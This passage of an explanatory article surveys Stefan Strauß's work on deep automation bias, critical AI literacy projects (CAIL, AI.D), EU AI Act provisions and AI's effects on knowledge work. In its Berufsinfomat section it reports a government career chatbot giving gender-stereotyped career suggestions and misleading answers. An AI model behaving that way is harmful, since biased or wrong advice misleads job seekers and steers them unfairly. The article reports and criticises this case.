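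People can also trust AI too little, which the model doesn't account for. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Some physicians presumably disregarded good advice. In a 2026 trial of 70 clinicians by Everett and colleagues, accuracy rose from 75% with conventional resources to 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. A review procedure that makes people more suspicious of AI could therefore prevent some errors but also lead them to miss some correct diagnoses.

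None of these experiments tests DAB's new claim that opaque, self-learning systems make automation bias worse. To test it, researchers would have to give two similar groups the same task, one with a rule-based system and the other with a learned system that makes as many mistakes, and compare how many of the mistakes each group accepts. Mistakes are harder to count with language models because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, their answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

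It is also doubtful whether "bias" is always the right word. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who fail to look at easily available contrary evidence from people who know of such evidence and follow the system anyway. Many of the users Strauß describes have no such evidence. A recruiter who sees only a score isn't making a mental error by failing to spot the bookshelf, and the remedy would be access to the system rather than a warning about human psychology.

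European law has so far emphasized the warning more. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias. (Psychologists had studied the bias since the 1990s, so the wording doesn't show that Strauß influenced it.) *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that this weak requirement may reflect how little scientists yet know about the bias's causes and remedies, and finds it unclear how authorities could enforce it. Under Strauß's stricter procedure, an employer would have to document checks and switch off a system that failed them, which an inspector could verify much more easily than a recruiter's awareness.

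Strauß has largely been right about opacity. Researchers still can't fully explain how a large neural network reaches its results, even though they can inspect every number in it. But they have partial methods, such as probes, which are small programs trained to detect particular information in a model's internal activity. His picture of AI that nobody can verify or control was too bleak, because developers can use these tools to monitor a model without fully understanding it, although the recruiter with the ranked list doesn't have them.

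Other researchers seem to have made little use of the term deep automation bias (DAB), and published criticism of it is hard to find. Strauß is still its main user, and in a later article he called DAB a central "meta-risk" of AI. He has also continued to work on the user's side of the model, in teaching projects on critical AI literacy and in interviews with people who use AI at work.

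## Interview research and teaching projects on AI at work and in education

The theory of deep automation bias (DAB) is partly about users, so it raises the question of what they need to know. Strauß took up this question in *Don't let me be misunderstood*, published in December 2021 in TATuP, a journal for technology assessment. He was dissatisfied with the two usual ways of discussing AI's risks, because ethical debates raise important questions but give little practical guidance, and technical programmes try to manage social risks with more technology. He proposed looking for mismatches between how a system behaves and how people use it in a particular setting, which he sees as a key trigger of bias and other harm. The article turns the main factors of DAB into indicators for detecting these mismatches.

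The indicators are meant to strengthen critical AI literacy, the ability to judge what an AI system does, where it fails and whether it suits a given task. Critical AI literacy has been Strauß's main subject since then.

### CAIL: twelve interviews about knowledge work

CAIL, short for critical AI literacy, took the subject into companies. The project began in January 2023 and ran for about a year and a half, with money from the Vienna Chamber of Labour's digitalisation fund. It dealt with knowledge work, which is mainly mental or social, such as diagnosis, teaching, journalism or programming. Strauß (2024), in *CAIL*, started from three theses:

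1. AI automates parts of knowledge work that only people could do before.
2. This increases the risks of automation, DAB in particular.
3. People need new skills to deal with these risks.

He reviewed studies, statistics and press reports. Between June 2023 and March 2024, he and his team interviewed 12 experts from fields such as journalism, IT, finance, medicine, education and employee representation. They discussed the interim results in two workshops with labour experts and works councillors, the elected representatives of a company's staff.

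Twelve interviews can show what kinds of problem occur and how experienced people explain them, but not how common the problems are. All 12 experts confirmed that people in their field misjudge AI results, but this could happen every day or twice a year. Strauß had also argued for the second and third theses before the project began, and experts who are asked about a risk will usually say it exists. The interviews are more informative where they add something the theory didn't predict. For example, employers tended to believe the promises of higher productivity and lower costs, while employees worried more about the consequences.

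### Extra work, casual use and hidden AI

Strauß's main finding is that AI creates work as well as saving it. Someone has to maintain the data, check the results, correct errors and look after the system, and companies rarely account for this work. Saving time in one department can then overload another. If a system doesn't fit the way people work, they may also keep using their old procedures alongside it and end up doing the same work twice.

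Strauß thinks a company's gains from AI depend on whether people use it as an expert tool or casually, for whatever comes up. His best example of an expert tool is medical imaging. A doctor examining a possible lung tumour may have to go through about 200 images by hand. Software can outline the tumour in advance, and the doctor can check the outline against the image. The task is clear, the user is trained and mistakes have serious consequences, so people take care. In ordinary office work and in schools, it is often unclear which task the AI should help with, and so what would count as a good result.

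This distinction is useful, but expertise protects people less than it suggests. Strauß himself cites skin cancer detection research, which found that faulty AI results could mislead specialists too.

Casual use also spreads without anyone deciding on it, because software companies add AI functions to operating systems and office programs that their customers already have. Strauß considers this an underestimated problem. A program may analyse employees' data in the background without their knowledge or their employer's. Switching to another product is difficult, even when the current one breaks the law. In March 2024, the EU's data protection supervisor found that the European Commission itself had used Microsoft 365 unlawfully. Austrian employers must tell the works council which personal data they process automatically, but according to the labour experts in the study, they often overlook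 this duty until the council asks.

One of Strauß's statistical arguments doesn't work. The share of Austrian companies using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. He plays down the increase because it came mainly from text tools, and says that companies even used AI less for some other purposes. But the figures he compares are shares of the companies that use AI, and that group had nearly doubled. Multiplying the two percentages gives the approximate share of all companies:

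| Purpose | Companies using AI, 2023 → 2024 | All companies, 2023 → 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising and processing text | 54% → 65% | 6% → 13% |
| Data analysis with machine learning | 43% → 34% | 5% → 7% |
| Automating processes or supporting decisions | 32% → 24% | 4% → 5% |

Text tools did grow fastest, as he says. The other uses grew too.

### The Berufsinfomat

Strauß's example of a badly planned system is the Berufsinfomat, a ChatGPT-based chatbot that the Austrian employment service offered to people looking for career information. Soon after its release, users found that it suggested different careers to men and women, in line with old stereotypes. It also had ChatGPT's usual weaknesses, including wrong or misleading answers. The website warned users not to enter personal data, even though the service advised people about their own careers. The employment service promised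 improvements.

Strauß sees the case as an example of what happens when an organisation introduces AI without clear requirements. He thinks the developers could have prevented many of the faults, including the stereotypes. He relied on press reports, so his account doesn't establish what requirements the employment service had set.

The case also shows that the organisation that buys or builds a system needs the literacy to test it, and that a course for users is a poor substitute for that testing. A young woman who asks the chatbot about careers sees only her own answer, which may look sensible. However critically she reads it, she cannot tell that a man with the same interests would have got a different one. To find this out, someone has to enter the same question for both and compare the answers. The employment service could have done this before the release, but its users could hardly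 have been expected to.

### Skills for staff and advice for companies

CAIL's practical result is a framework for teaching basic knowledge about AI in companies. According to ITA's *How will artificial intelligence transform the working practices of knowledge work?* (2024), it centres on two skills, interpretative capacity and coping capacity. In his 2025 interview with the employment service, Strauß similarly said that people need to be able to interpret a text or picture correctly in its context and to solve the problems that arise when the AI gets something wrong. He added, "a little provocatively", that so-called digital skills were the last thing anyone needed.

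Strauß advises companies to answer the management theorist Peter Drucker's question "what is the task?" before they introduce AI, and to estimate the additional work along with the savings. He also wants them to involve staff and the works council from the planning stage, and to make clear to everyone where they use AI and for what purpose. He recommends considering open-source systems, which can reduce dependence on a few large suppliers.

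He is sceptical of the common advice to build trust in AI. Trust makes people accept a system, but the system they accept may be useless or even illegal. He would rather users could tell when a result is usable. They need time to check results and the authority to reject them, so training staff without giving them that time does not follow his advice.

European law relies more on training. The original 2024 wording of Article 4 of the EU AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty for itself and the member states to encourage companies to take such measures.

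The CAIL report's explanations of AI contain mistakes that matter in a text about AI literacy. Strauß writes that generative AI is based on generative adversarial networks, an older technique used mainly for images, but chatbots such as ChatGPT use a different kind of network. He also writes that a system for recognising cats would mistake frogs for cats if it were also trained on pictures of frogs. In fact, training on correctly labelled pictures of both teaches the system to tell them apart. A works councillor who relied on this passage might advise against the varied training data that makes a system more reliable.

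### AI.D: teaching about AI and democracy

Schools and universities have a similar problem to companies, since students were using AI long before most institutions had a policy on it. Strauß cites a German survey of more than 6,300 students, 63% of whom had used AI tools for their studies. He also cites a 2023 UNESCO survey of some 450 schools and universities, over 90% of which had no guidelines on AI.

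AI.D, "Artificial Intelligence and the Shaping of Democracy", produced teaching materials on the subject between January 2024 and June 2026. It was an Erasmus+ project, which means that the EU paid for it through its education programme. The Institute for Didactics of Democracy at Leibniz University Hannover led the project. ITA and four other organisations took part:

- Arbeit und Leben, a German adult education organisation
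- HTL Wien West, a technical secondary school in Vienna
- Democracy Centre Vienna
- LUCA School of Arts in Genk, Belgium

The project was mainly for teachers and students in vocational education. Democracy Centre Vienna says it aimed to help them understand AI and automated decision-making and engage with both critically. The subject relates to democracy because such systems increasingly make decisions about people who had no say in whether or how to use them, and people who don't know that a system exists can't object to it or demand a change.

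The partners planned four animated videos, four online courses and a three-module training concept for teachers. Strauß wrote the teaching units for the first module, "Not everything is AI", which covers what counts as AI. This is a sensible starting point because people call anything from a simple sorting rule to a chatbot "AI", and the risks differ. ITA reports that the partners tested the materials in pilot studies with educational institutions and used the findings to develop a course that combines online and classroom teaching. The materials are free, and the Erasmus+ programme recognised the project as "good practice".

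A pilot study can show that a lesson is clear and that teachers can use it. It is harder to show that students later catch more of an AI system's mistakes. Some physicians followed faulty ChatGPT advice even after 20 hours of AI training, which is a reason not to assume that the lesson has this effect.

The project ended with a 16-page policy paper, *Towards future-proof education policy & practice* (2026), in which Strauß and six colleagues from the partner organisations make recommendations on the use of AI in education. LUCA School of Arts' *AI.D* announced that the recommendations would reflect the views of both vocational students and the partners.

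In February 2026 Strauß also published an article in the Austrian social science journal SWS-Rundschau on AI, knowledge work and how to teach critical AI literacy. Its title is a question about whether AI and knowledge work are opposed. His talks that spring covered AI errors and the gap between synthetic and authentic data. On 16 June he spoke at a Vienna public library on "AI between hype and reality".

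### What Strauß says AI can and can't do

Strauß's case for critical AI literacy depends partly on his view of AI, which he put most plainly in the July 2025 interview. He said he used AI mainly for testing, apart from translation and the occasional transcript or illustration. Checking and correcting the results, especially from generative tools, in his experience often took clearly more effort than they were worth. He thought AI could help with routine tasks but couldn't solve complex problems alone, because these differ each time and can't be reduced to fixed steps. He therefore considered call centre jobs to be at greater risk than more demanding ones.

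He expected AI to reshape work, ideally for the better, rather than simply take it away, but warned that it could also make jobs more monotonous and turn skilled people into assistants to a machine. He was more optimistic about specialised systems in medicine and the media. In a radio interview the same month, he said that many companies lacked the expertise to know what to do with AI, and that it added value where it complemented expertise they already had (ITA, 2026).

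In the CAIL report, Strauß makes the stronger claim that AI can never create new knowledge and can only combine and process existing information. He bases this on a definition of knowledge as information combined with experience, context, interpretation and reflection. He argues that AI produces only information because it has no experience and can't reflect.

### New knowledge and complex problems

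The claim about new knowledge is hard to defend in any practical sense. The CAIL report itself mentions that AI helped find previously unknown ancient ground drawings in Peru, and that an AI system helped scientists discover new protein structures in 2020, work that won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. The system, AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks and has given biologists the likely shapes of millions of proteins that nobody had measured.

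AlphaFold learned from shapes that people had measured, so one could still call its predictions a recombination of existing data, but human scientists build on existing results too. One could also keep to the definition, by which a prediction becomes knowledge only when a person understands it. The claim is then true whatever AI achieves, so a company can't learn from it what AI can do.

AlphaFold also counts against the claim about complex problems. Strauß defines a complex task as one with no clear solution path that can be set out in advance. Predicting protein shapes fits this definition well, because researchers had looked for a reliable method for about 50 years without finding one.

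Protein researchers have a clear test of success, because they can measure a protein's shape in the laboratory and compare it with the prediction. Many problems at work have no such test. A personnel manager deciding what makes a good employee, or a school deciding what pupils should still learn to do without AI, can't compare the answer with a measurement. Strauß's argument is much stronger for these problems, and it would be clearer if he separated tasks without a known method from tasks without an agreed goal.

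### Is checking still more work than it saves?

This part of his argument has aged quickly, as software development shows. In 2024 Strauß wrote that AI could help with small pieces of a program but couldn't generate complete, usable applications, and that faster programming meant lower quality. Two years later GitHub, a platform for software developers, used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its coding assistant in more than 800,000 lines of new code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), an article by Engineer's Codex, this took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and the AI cost about $120,000. He estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

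Programming is a favourable case because developers can run a program to see whether it works. This suggests that AI saves the most work where its results are easy to check, which is a better rule than Strauß's distinction between routine and complex tasks. He comes close to this when he notes that people can judge an AI-made picture at a glance but have to read an AI-written text from beginning to end. A 50-page summary of documents the user hasn't read takes a lot of work to check, however good the system is, because the user can only find out what it left out by reading the documents.

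The best reply in Strauß's defence is that checking and understanding remain human work even where AI succeeds. Automatic tests can check a program, but a developer still has to decide what the program should do and whether the tests cover it. A doctor still has to decide what an outlined tumour means for the patient. This is a good argument for teaching the skills Strauß wants to teach, but it doesn't show that checking often takes more effort than AI saves. Strauß gave no measurements for that claim in the interview, and the balance will vary by task.

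Strauß doesn't seem to have revised his view publicly. The titles of his talks and articles up to June 2026 continue the themes of the CAIL report.

### Jobs that nobody advertises

Strauß said in July 2025 that no Austrian data showed people losing their jobs because of AI. ITA's *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a paper for the Austrian parliament, cites early evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) that AI could make it harder for beginners to start a career. Data on job losses may miss this effect because they don't include people who never got a job.

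Strauß's own institute has become more worried. Its paper, which also cites the CAIL report, calls job losses in the near future likely but stresses how uncertain the evidence is. Like Strauß, it describes the productivity gains as limited so far, citing a 2025 study in which about 95% of organisations had no measurable return on their investment in generative AI. But it identifies pressure on well-paid, skilled work in finance, law and IT, whereas Strauß had expected routine jobs to suffer most. The two views overlap on entry-level jobs in these professions, which consist largely of simpler tasks that people can learn from books.

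The paper also raises a difficulty for his best reply. Checking an AI system takes judgement and experience, which people normally acquire in the entry-level jobs that companies may now cut. Experienced staff can also lose these skills if they rely too much on the system. If that happens, companies will need more people who can check AI results while training fewer of them. A course in critical AI literacy can explain why a diagnosis or a contract needs checking, but it can't replace the years of practice needed to find the mistakes.
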